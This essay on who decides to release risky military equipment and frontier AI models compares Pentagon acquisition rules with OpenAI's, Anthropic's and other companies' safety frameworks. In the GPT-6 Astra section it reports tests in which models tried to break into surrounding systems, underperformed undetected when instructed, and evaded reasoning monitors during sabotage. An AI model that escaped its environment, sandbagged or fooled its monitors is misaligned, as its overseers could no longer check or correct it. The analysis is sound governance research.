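Congress ordered rapid procedures in section 806 of Public Law 107-314, passed in 2002, but a law or regulation could still hold up an urgent program. Two years later, Congress added the power to waive such rules. The waiver power began as a House proposal for cases where troops had died, the combatant commander urgently needed equipment, and delay would mean more deaths, according to the legislative history reproduced by Wifcon, a website on federal contracting.

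The law is now section 3601 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Procedures for urgent acquisition and deployment of capabilities*. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense can make the required written determination that the military urgently needs something to remove a documented deficiency. The deficiency must have caused combat casualties or be likely to, or must affect an operation in a way that could cause deaths or make a critical mission fail. A separate clause covers cyberattacks.

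The Secretary then designates a senior official, who aims to award a contract within 15 days. Strictly speaking, it is this official who does the waiving. The official may set aside any law or regulation on four subjects:

- the requirement or specification for the weapon
- its research, development, test and evaluation
- its production, fielding and sustainment
- the choice of contractor and the award of the contract

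To waive a rule, the official must determine in writing that it would unnecessarily impede the work. The official cannot waive laws that impose civil or criminal penalties, laws on the proper spending of appropriated money, or the requirements of section 3601 itself. Section 3601 requires an operational assessment under procedures that DOT&E prescribes, so the official can waive much of the testing but not all of it.

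Section 3601 also requires that whoever decides on deployment receive information about any deficiency in meeting the original requirement. But the process may not require a deficiency of capability found in the assessment to be "the determining factor in deciding whether to deploy the capability".

Congress banned any rule that would automatically stop deployment after a failed test, whatever the commander's situation. The official who decides can still refuse to deploy because of the failure. In principle, the ban is rather good for accountability. The official must be told of the fault and cannot blame a rule for the outcome, so a decision to deploy is an informed personal judgment. In practice, the ban also weakens anyone who wants to stop the weapon, because no test result can stop it by itself.

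Congress made a different choice for Special Operations Command, which can use its own rapid procedure. Under it, the commander who requests an item also accepts the risk. A deficiency again cannot be the determining factor, but the command can deploy a deficient item only if its commander determines that the deficiency is acceptable for reasons of national security. Congress limited the procedure to $50 million a year and to no more items than the system's low-rate initial production, and it required notice to the defense committees within 48 hours of each use.

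The general authority has looser reporting requirements. The notice to Congress must identify the item, the expected cost and the source of the money, but need not mention waivers or known faults. The Department of Defense's *Rapid Acquisition Authority (RAA)* (2019) requires the senior official to report every waiver to the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell. The official can delegate the authority further, but must send the cell a copy of the delegation. The Air Force could have kept the same rule for its urgent programs.

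### Army materiel release before 2026

After the MDA approves production of a weapon, the Army must still find that it is safe, suitable and supportable enough to issue to soldiers. This finding is called materiel release.

The U.S. Army's *Policy for Interim Materiel Release (IMR) to Approved Units* (2002) set the rules for early fielding to the new Stryker brigades, the Digitized Corps and other units that Army headquarters named. It covered only systems that had not yet reached the production milestone. The developer had to produce a safety statement from the Army Materiel Command, an independent logistician's opinion, and a signed comparison of what the equipment could do with what the Army had asked for. Munitions needed further documents, including a certified procedure for making a dud safe.

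The developer and a general officer from the command receiving the equipment then signed a memorandum of agreement. By signing, they accepted the known conditions, the limits on support and the restrictions on use. A "get-well plan" listed what was still wrong and when the developer would fix it.

Neither of them could release the equipment. The commander of the relevant branch of the Army Materiel Command had to sign the release after a review board had looked at the file. The release lasted up to a year and could be extended at most twice, for a year each time. Each extension needed an updated plan and that commander's approval again.

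Responsibility here is about as clear as it gets in early fielding, because the file would show who built the equipment, who agreed to take it with its faults, and who released it. The receiving general might be far from the danger, since the policy's example was the logistics chief of Army Forces Command. But that general belonged to the command whose soldiers would use the equipment, and could decline to sign.

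Later regulations kept an urgent materiel release for weapons and other equipment that met an urgent operational need. It let the Army issue them with less documentation, before the evidence for a full release was ready.

### One executive for delivery and release

In July 2026 the Army moved release decisions for all its programs, urgent or not, to its portfolio acquisition executives (PAEs). This fits a wider policy, as the Department of War now wants buyers to prefer products that arrive faster "even when they do not meet every requirement".

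*Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery* (McCallum, 2026) describes the six-month pilot behind the change. McCallum leads materiel release policy for the Army, so this is the reformers' own account. The pilot involved 26 programs. A photo caption gives 14 as the number taking part, which would leave 12 for the control group McCallum mentions.

Programs in the pilot first rated their tolerance for risk by urgency, expected life, scale of fielding and complexity. They then picked the requirements relevant to their equipment from a library. Under the old process, they had started with a long checklist and argued for removing items. Finally, they agreed up front with the safety, test and support specialists on what evidence a release would need.

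These are sensible changes. McCallum says that under the old process, programs spent their time on memoranda that repeated other reviews, and equipment could sit for months without senior leaders knowing. Agreeing early on evidence also lets a safety office ask for a test while there is still time to run it.

McCallum calls the pilot a clear success. Programs reported less paperwork and faster decisions, and one, for small drones that the Army calls launched effects, reported gaining more than eight months. The Army compared timelines, workload and outcomes, but McCallum gives no figures for accidents or for faults that soldiers found after delivery, and six months would be too short to learn much about either. The evidence supports the claim about speed, but the claim that soldiers are as safe as before depends on the judgment of the people who ran the pilot.

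McCallum argues that the new policy "aligns decision authority with accountability", because the PAE is already responsible for delivering the equipment. The argument has some merit. When a developer prepares the file and a separate commander approves it, the developer can blame the Materiel Command for clearing the weapon, and the commander can say that the file looked complete. An approver who is not accountable for late delivery also has little reason not to ask for another document.

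The Army has made it easier to identify who is responsible for an accident, but that is only part of accountability. The PAE answers mainly for delivery and now also decides whether the equipment is safe enough to deliver. A PAE who refuses delays their own program, and one who approves too early may have moved to another post before the first accident. The Army removed the separate approver, who could refuse without harming their own program and might have prevented an accident.

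McCallum mentions no signature from the receiving command. The Army could bring back the 2002 rule and keep the single decision-maker. The PAE would decide, and a general on the receiving side would countersign the list of known faults. This would take a few days and again give a say to someone whose soldiers are exposed to the risk.

### The GBU-28, 1991

The GBU-28 is a laser-guided bomb of nearly 5,000 pounds that the Air Force built during the Gulf War to reach Iraqi command bunkers too deep for its existing bombs. Engineers made the first casings from surplus eight-inch howitzer barrels. Work on the casings began at the start of February 1991, and the program received official approval on February 14.

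Testing took days. An F-111 dropped a bomb on a Nevada range to check the guidance and fins, and the bomb buried itself deep in the desert. On February 26 engineers fired another on a rocket sled through more than 20 feet of concrete. The next day the Air Force flew two bombs to Saudi Arabia, and that night F-111s dropped both on a bunker at al-Taji, north of Baghdad. One missed and the other penetrated, and the ceasefire came within hours.

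The tests showed that the bomb could steer and break through concrete, which commanders cared about most, but not how reliably it would do so. Two successes in two trials rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 78 percent. The tests showed even less about rarer dangers to the people who loaded the bomb and flew with it, such as a fault in a warhead that laboratory staff had filled by hand.

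The usual published account gives the date of the go-ahead but doesn't name the official who gave it or the person who accepted the safety risk on behalf of the aircrews. A signed order may well exist in Air Force archives. Responsibility for dropping the bomb is easier to trace, since Lieutenant General Charles Horner ran the air campaign under General Norman Schwarzkopf. Issuing the bomb after two main tests was a separate decision, and the two men's command of the war doesn't prove that either of them made it.

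The bomb worked well enough for the Air Force to keep it, so nobody had much reason to ask who had accepted the risk. If one had detonated on a runway, investigators would have wanted to know who that was, but the public history records only a date.

The GBU-28 would require more paperwork under the present rules. Central Command would submit the need, the Chairman would validate it, and an MDA would sign a memorandum approving production. If DOT&E oversaw the program, the director would have to concur. DOT&E is supposed to receive test plans 60 days before testing starts, but the whole GBU-28 program took about four weeks, so someone would have to shorten or waive that period. Instruction 5000.81 leaves such waivers to the MDA, who must record them in the decision memorandum.

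## Who decides on release at AI companies

AI companies write their own rules on who may accept the risk of releasing a model. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all published safety frameworks, but OpenAI and Anthropic are the most specific about who decides. The chief executive decides at OpenAI, and the chief executive and one other officer decide at Anthropic.

### The chief executive's signature at OpenAI

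Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) gives the release decision to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning "the CEO or a person designated by them". That person makes every final decision under the framework, including "accepting any residual risks and making deployment go/no-go decisions". OpenAI's separate governance framework for regulators, published in May 2026, describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's approach and refers readers to Appendix B for details of who decides (OpenAI 2026).

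Company staff first run automated tests on a model and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented danger, for example by helping an expert develop a new pathogen. If the tests leave doubt, the group can ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies.

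When a model crosses a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could happen, match safeguards to each, estimate how well the safeguards work, and assess the remaining risk. The group can recommend release to the chief executive, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others.

The group depends heavily on the person it advises. Leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms, and can decide without it because the group has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible. The group does make the final decision on whether the framework covers a doubtful case. That matters because a model outside the framework doesn't need a recommendation.

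In a weapons program, more senior officials must sign for more serious risks. At OpenAI, more serious risks require stronger safeguards, but the chief executive signs in every case, and nobody in the company is more senior. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The Pentagon's senior signatories are meant to be removed from the schedule, but a chief executive is responsible for the schedule, the revenue and the race with competitors.

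Appendix B also sets no limit on delegation. The chief executive could let a subordinate accept the risk of a High or a Critical model, and the appendix does not require the delegation to be in writing.

The procedure covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By contrast, the military's Catastrophic category starts at one death. Appendix B doesn't assign anyone to accept the risk of lesser harms, though OpenAI has other safety measures for them. The 2025 version also moved persuasion, such as political manipulation, out of the framework and into the company's usage policies. The governance framework of May 2026 covers harmful manipulation again, for legal purposes, though OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory.

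### From a fixed limit to a judgment

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, also gave the decision to the chief executive or a delegate, and the board could reverse it. But that version limited what they could approve. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarizes the framework's restrictions on deployment and development by risk level. Staff graded a model's risk, with safeguards in place, as low, medium, high or critical. The company could release a model only if the grade was medium or lower, and develop it further only if the grade was high or lower.

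The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework dropped that limit and the low and medium grades. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the loss of the limit alongside the removal of persuasion. OpenAI's change log calls the old practice of repeating capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". The criticism is fair, because a model that refuses every test question looks harmless, but an attacker who gets past the refusals will still have access to the dangerous ability. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately and asks whether together they "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

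OpenAI's 2025 rules are better for studying safeguards than its 2023 rules, but they constrain the chief executive less. The 2023 rules barred the release of any model graded high, regardless of the chief executive's opinion. Under the 2025 rules, the chief executive decides whether the risk is small enough, and OpenAI has published no numerical threshold for that decision.

### The board committee's power to halt a release

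The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board, is above the chief executive. Under Appendix B, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. In an update for the February 2025 Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversees major model releases.

The committee's power became more definite in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have opposed the change, agreed to it in return for commitments from OpenAI. The committee stayed with the Foundation and can require safeguards, including a halt to a release, even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. Its chair sits on the Foundation's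 board and can observe the company's board but not join it. The chair at the time was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

These terms give the committee real independence from the people selling the product, but a release doesn't need its agreement. The Pentagon's testing director must concur before an urgent program under that office's oversight goes ahead, whereas an OpenAI release goes ahead unless the committee intervenes. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee studied and approved a model or never discussed it.

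The committee also relies on the company for most of what it knows. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. Appendix B had required the advisory group's review for every deployment under the framework. The change may just be loose drafting in a blog post, but a company should state precisely whether review is compulsory.

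### Anthropic's two officers and its Trust

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.4, of July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision together. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards.

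The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect directors to its board. It is Anthropic's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's committee, which can halt a particular release. The Trust ordinarily can't do that, but it can change who sits on the board that employs the chief executive. It therefore has a strong influence on who runs the company over several years, but little influence on an imminent release.

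The Trust has some say over the evidence. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.2 in April let the Trust request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, gave it the power to approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses, and required the company to brief it regularly. The approval power is useful because a company that chooses its own reviewers could choose lenient ones.

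Risk Reports cover all the models Anthropic has deployed and come out every three to six months, instead of with each release. This suits risks that build up across several models, but the fullest public justification for a release may come after the decision. If Anthropic published a report in January and released a model in February, the next regular report might not appear until July. The policy allows updates on individual models between reports, and the May 2026 version refined how they work.

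Anthropic has been fairly open about how uncertain its determinations are. In February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments needed were "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, though the policy would have required one only above the threshold. That was sensible, because the company had a reason to prefer the answer it reached.

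A company can enforce a rule against itself and then loosen it. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of its own policy in four areas, including a round of evaluations that it finished three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. Few people would mind a three-day delay, and longer intervals may well produce better tests. But this comes very close to a company doubling its own deadline after missing it, and a weapons program can't edit Instruction 5000.88 to do the same.

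Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy clarified that the company can still pause development even where the policy doesn't require it. Much of the decision now rests on the two officers' judgment.

### The argument from marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other companies' models already pose. A company can argue that a release is acceptable because attackers could already get much the same help elsewhere.

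The argument is sometimes right. Suppose one poorly guarded model already gives criminals a 5 percent chance of carrying out a disastrous cyberattack this year. A second company has a similar model. Mostly the same criminals would use it, so releasing it would raise the chance to 5.5 percent. Holding it back would lower the risk by only half a percentage point and would deny it to people who would use it for defense.

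If five companies have such models on the market, each can truthfully report that withdrawing its own would make little difference, even though withdrawing all five would remove the whole danger. Nobody has then accepted the combined risk, because each chief executive has accepted only the small risk from their own company's model. The first company to release can't argue that its model adds little risk, so companies benefit from waiting until a competitor has released.

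OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this, then judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are decent, but they tie the minimum level of protection to the least careful company in the market. If a reckless developer blocked 20 percent of dangerous requests, a company that blocked 30 percent could still claim to have stronger safeguards.

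The Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are adequate for any covered release, and no such conditions apply. Marginal risk can therefore influence a decision without anybody formally lowering a safeguard or announcing it.

Anthropic deals with the problem by requiring its board and the Trust to approve when marginal risk plays a major part in the case for going ahead. Of these companies' rules, this is the closest to the military's practice of requiring more senior signatures for greater risks, though it depends on the kind of argument and not on the size of the danger. It puts a tempting argument before people who gain less from accepting it. But somebody must decide whether marginal risk plays a "major" part, and company officers in a hurry have a reason to write the case so that it doesn't.

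### Four other frameworks

The 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's framework require a safety case before general release of a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. A corporate governance body must find the case adequate. The February 2025 edition gives several councils as examples of such a body, but readers cannot tell from it which one decided on a given model.

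Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a leadership team reviews the evidence and then approves the model, asks for more testing, or requires more safeguards. Meta also built marginal risk into its thresholds, which depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so an ability that attackers could find elsewhere would not count.

Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance program, or their delegates. Staff must make the case that the model's risk is low or medium after safeguards, and that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The limit on risk is much like the one OpenAI dropped.

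xAI published numbers in August 2025. For example, it said it would release a system only if the system answered fewer than one in 20 requests for certain dangerous help. It planned to appoint "risk owners" but didn't say who would make the release decision. A number is easy to check, and an outsider could fault xAI for missing it. Nobody in particular would have to answer for choosing one in 20 over one in 200.

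| Company | Who assesses | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff, sometimes with outside testers | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | A system card with each major release, including a summary of the safeguards |
| Anthropic | Staff | Internal reviewers, and outside ones for some Risk Reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; it and the Trust must approve first if marginal risk is a major argument | System cards, and Risk Reports every three to six months |
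| Google DeepMind | Staff | The authors of the safety case | A corporate governance body | Nobody specified | Model cards and reports |
| Meta | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several fields | A leadership team | Nobody specified | The framework and some test results |
| Microsoft | Staff | Staff, through a written recommendation | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Nobody specified | The framework and model documentation |
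| xAI | Staff | Nobody specified | Nobody specified | Nobody specified | The framework, its numerical limits and some test results |

Where the table has "nobody specified", a chief executive or a board can still overrule a subordinate under ordinary company law, but the framework doesn't specify when they would.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) similarly finds that providers keep discretion at key decision points and that most lack any mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions. It also finds that providers have weakened some commitments without clear justification. It suggests that they could improve a good deal by copying each other's best practices. Anthropic's approval rule for marginal risk, OpenAI's committee and xAI's numbers would together make a fairly strong framework, but no company has all three.

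### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented test of these rules, because the model reached a threshold at which the company had said work should stop. Under the 2025 framework, a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. At that level, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

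| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI put on record |
|---|---|
| August 7 | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security controls. |
| August 18 | It had paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It promised to revise the framework. |
| September 1 | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were sufficient for release. The large run had restarted on August 28. |
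| September 3 | The advisory group had made a recommendation and "OpenAI leadership" had made its determination. Release began. |

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on August 7, a day after reaching its conclusion. It had only preliminary results, but it began strengthening its controls as if Astra might be Critical. The governance framework also describes treating a model as over a threshold when the company can't rule that out. This practice resembles the Pentagon's software rule, which counts a missing test as a risk. OpenAI deserves credit for following the practice when doing so was expensive.

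It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule on halting. It paused only the Astra work that didn't meet the new controls, so development slowed but didn't stop. Fortune (2026) linked the two-week pause to the framework's commitment and reported that it was the first time OpenAI had paused AI development over safety. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the pause as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra.

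A lenient reader could say that the August 7 controls were the required standard, so work that met them could proceed. A strict reader would point out that the 2025 framework describes a High standard at length but contains no Critical standard. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI describes what the safeguards must do, such as "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model against hardened systems, but gives no measure of how robust is enough. The rule was also weaker than it sounds, because the company could end the halt by specifying a standard, and the chief executive, who wanted to release the model, had the final say on the framework.

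The delay involved real security work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On August 18, many workloads still had to be moved to more secure systems.

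There was also some doubt about who was assessing the risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. If the newspaper was right, the company reorganized its assessors weeks before their most important assessment.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a public document on the model's tests and safeguards, is the main account of the evidence. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra attacked a hardened operating system and within 12 hours found several previously unknown flaws and built a working exploit. Irregular, an outside security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.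 OpenAI did not use that result to argue that Astra fell short of Critical, though it could have.

The evidence on safeguards was good but left a lot to judgment. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of cyberattack requests that used tricks to get around its training, compared with 59 percent for Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working against Astra, an attacker who tried ten would have about a 59 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's classifiers and account bans. The remaining risk depends mostly on how much those layers reduce the attacker's chance of success, which the people who reviewed the fuller internal report have to judge.

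OpenAI also had to consider attacks that Astra might start on its own. In a simulated test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. On September 9, six days after release, OpenAI amended the card to explain how this test related to Astra's training and to add that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

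The backup against this danger is a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and stops suspicious actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, concedes that this monitoring had become less dependable. Astra controls its reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to underperform, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI responds that most of these results come from tests that told the model to evade, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. That is a reasonable case for release, but it means OpenAI relied more on the model's good behavior just as that behavior became harder to check.

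The system card describes its section on safeguards as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report. According to the card, that report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for public launch. Under the definition in Appendix B, the decision belonged to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or to someone he had designated. The passage doesn't specify which, give the group's reasoning, or mention the board's safety committee. *Path to Astra* and the safety overview don't mention the committee either, so these documents don't show whether the committee reviewed the release.

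OpenAI staggered access to GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A limited set of organizations in a program called Daybreak Access came first, with paying users and developers to follow "in the coming days". The most advanced cybersecurity abilities remained limited to a small group of testers.

### How the companies do on the five tests

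The companies do best on written records that others can read. Anyone can download the Astra card and learn that its monitoring had weakened, while a soldier's family would struggle to get the equivalent document for a launcher. OpenAI also records the advisory group's decisions and reasoning internally, and its employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. But each company chooses what to publish. OpenAI may redact its findings to protect intellectual property or safety, and it keeps the full Safeguards Report internal.

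In November 2026, OpenAI admitted four outside groups, which Zvi lists as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. He argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September. Apollo has a team of six and four months. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to attest. The first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, so they don't independently assess whether a model should be released.

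Companies can also withdraw a model after release, an advantage that no weapons program has. The model runs on computers the company controls, so the company can narrow access, add a safeguard for every user overnight, or switch the model off. An Army office that finds a fault in 40 launchers has to reach 40 crews. A company loses this advantage if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then run a copy. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo an attack or remove malicious code the model has already written.

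Staged access can't show much about how a model's safeguards hold up against criminals, who get access at general release. The first users of Astra were organizations in OpenAI's own access program, and trusted organizations are the least likely to attempt a serious attack. Their experience can show whether the model misbehaves by itself or blocks honest work. A gap of a few days before general release also leaves little time to learn anything and change course.

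OpenAI and Anthropic mostly make it possible to name the people who decide on release. Their chief executives are publicly known, and Anthropic's second signatory holds a specific post. OpenAI is less clear when it writes "leadership" in a system card, which it could fix by adding a sentence with the name and the date of the decision. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft identify a group or a class of officers, and xAI is less specific.

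None of the six companies requires more senior approval as the danger grows, except under Anthropic's rule on marginal risk. The obvious remedy at OpenAI would be to require the safety committee's agreement before the release of any Critical model. The committee can already stop a release, so the only change would be that it must record a vote where it can now stay silent. This would add a few days to a decision that took four weeks in Astra's case.

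The frameworks also give no vote to users, or to the hospitals and utilities that a hacker might attack with a model's help. Some outside experts give advice, but the companies choose them.

At OpenAI, the Foundation's committee can stop a release from outside the business, while at Anthropic such a power exists only when marginal risk is a major argument. After a release, any consequences depend mostly on the board. Directors can dismiss a chief executive who accepted a risk they find intolerable, but the dismissal may not last. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, for other reasons, and he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

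## Advice, veto and override: safety boards and safety teams

The people who assess a risk rarely have the authority to accept it, so it matters what they can do when they object. Some can only advise, and the person who decides may go ahead anyway. Others issue a certificate that the project needs before it can proceed. A few can stop a project that does not otherwise need their approval.

"Veto" can mean either withholding a required certificate or forbidding an action, and the two have different results when nobody acts. Suppose the expert on a launcher's warhead goes on leave for a month. The launchers stay in the warehouse if the Army needs the expert's certificate, but they ship if the expert can only forbid it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can advise, and the safety committee of its board can forbid. The Pentagon's testing director in effect issues a certificate for the urgent programs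 that office oversees.

An override is a decision by someone with higher authority to go ahead despite a refusal. A decision-maker can ignore advice without an override, so there may be no record that they did.

### What the military boards can do

The Army, Navy and Air Force each have a standing board on munitions safety. All three helped write the Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014), which covers the evidence a program assembles when the boards review a weapon together.

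The Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board is advisory. According to a 2005 briefing by NOSSA, the Navy's ordnance safety office, the board's authority comes partly from a rule that lets the Chief of Naval Operations set up "system safety advisory boards". Its members come from the fleet, naval aviation, the Naval Safety Center and the bomb disposal community, among others. The Navy and Marine Corps Public Health Center's *Weapon System Explosive Safety Review Board* describes the work of one member office, which makes recommendations to the responsible systems commander or program executive.

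That official can go ahead against the recommendation, as long as someone of the right rank signs for each hazard. The board's influence therefore depends a good deal on whether it can change a hazard's risk level. Suppose the Navy puts the launcher on a ship, and the program rates an accidental explosion of the warhead as Improbable. The risk is then Medium, and the program manager can sign for it. If the board thinks that fires on deck raise the probability to Remote, the risk would be Serious, which requires a more senior signature and the users' concurrence. The program can dispute the board's estimate, but the executive above the program manager will have heard about the disagreement.

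The Air Force's Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board has more power, because it certifies the design safety of conventional bombs and missiles before units use them in operations. An official who wants to field an uncertified munition needs an exemption from the certification requirement. In an urgent case, Rapid Acquisition Authority might provide one, since it covers regulations on fielding.

The Navy's Laser Safety Review Board is somewhere between an adviser and a certifier. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Response to Nonlethal Laser Dazzler Urgent Request* (2011), the board evaluates a laser's hazards and "renders an opinion on its safety and use". The Marine Corps treated a favorable opinion as a condition of use. Under 2002 rules, Navy and Marine commands had to make sure that the board reviewed every laser meant for combat. Before the board's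 review, engineers at Dahlgren, a naval weapons laboratory in Virginia, measured the distance within which the beam could injure an eye.

| Body | Power | If the body does nothing | Who can go ahead against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy explosives board | Advises | The responsible official still decides | The official whose rank matches the risk |
| Navy laser board | Gives an opinion that commanders treat as a certificate | The laser stays out of use | Possibly an official with power to waive the rule |
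| Air Force munitions board | Certifies | The munition stays out of use | An official with power to waive the rule |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises | The chief executive can decide without it | The chief executive or a delegate |
| OpenAI's board safety committee | Can forbid | The release goes ahead | Nobody in the business |

### The laser dazzlers, 2005 to 2007

A laser dazzler temporarily obscures vision with an intense green light. Marines in western Iraq wanted dazzlers for their checkpoints and convoys, where they warned approaching drivers with flares and smoke and sometimes opened fire on cars that kept coming. The light can cause permanent blindness, and since 1997 Pentagon policy has banned lasers designed to blind.

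In June 2005 the commander of II Marine Expeditionary Force (II MEF), then in western Iraq, made an urgent request for dazzlers. The commander named a particular device, made by LE Systems of Connecticut, which *50 Iraqis dead from laser shortfall* (2007) priced at about $8,000, but didn't specify how it should perform. The Marine Corps' development command had to work that out with II MEF, and they settled on a beam that could obscure vision at 250 meters by night and 100 meters by day.

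The Air Force Research Laboratory evaluated four lasers, and only the LE Systems dazzler and one made by B.E. Meyers met the standard. The Marine Corps' buyers preferred the Meyers laser after comparing price, toughness, batteries and production capacity. The II MEF commander accepted the substitute. Navy lawyers and treaty officials cleared it, and by late February 2006 the chairman of the laser board had temporarily approved it.

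The next month I MEF, a sister formation, replaced II MEF in Iraq. The chairman of the Marine Corps panel that reviews solutions to urgent requests should have considered the Meyers laser immediately. Instead, he delayed it to seek the agreement of I MEF, whose staff wanted the LE Systems dazzler even if it took longer. The two staffs argued for nearly four months, and their generals did not intervene.

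The development command chose the Meyers laser despite I MEF's objection. The paperwork then took more than two months, partly because staff had to submit the briefing package three times. The Marine Corps ordered 400 lasers for $3.6 million on November 1, 2006.

I MEF then bought its own dazzlers. On November 10 a contracting officer paid a trading company in Kuwait $323,324 for 28 LE Systems dazzlers, which the I MEF commander wanted to test in a dangerous area. That model had failed Dahlgren's hazard evaluation, and the laser board had not approved it. I MEF's former deputy commander told the Inspector General that his command had thought it was the better and cheaper laser. But each one cost about $11,500 in this purchase, compared with $9,000 for the approved laser.

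In December the commander of Marine Forces Central Command, who was responsible for Marines in the region, stopped the use of the 28 dazzlers because the board had given no favorable recommendation. The board's opinion had not prevented the purchase and needed a senior commander to enforce it.

I MEF never fielded the devices. When a Marine program manager examined them in 2009, nine of the 28 didn't work and 16 lacked proper labels for the hazard distance. The board had assessed the eye hazard, not the workmanship, but its refusal also kept poorly made devices away from the checkpoints.

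The safety board had approved a usable alternative to the LE Systems dazzler by February 2006, and the six months of delay that the Inspector General considered avoidable all came after that. In the best-known account of the dispute, however, the safety review caused the delay. The Sun Journal summarized a report by Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser to the Marine Corps, who wrote that authorities in the United States had barred the dazzlers for lack of a safety review. That is true of the LE Systems device.

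The Inspector General called the approved laser "inherently dangerous" for its purpose because it relied on procedures instead of design to protect people's eyes. The Marine Corps later added a module designed to shut off the beam when something came too close. *Review of Laser Dazzler Used by Marines in Iraq Cites Safety Issues*, a press report reposted on a flashlight forum, mentions possible eye injuries among the Marines who used the laser, but also reports that the Marines surveyed thought it effective in preventing shootings. The board's temporary approval let the laser go to Iraq with a real residual risk, which was probably the right decision given the alternative at the checkpoints.

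### Who answered for the delay

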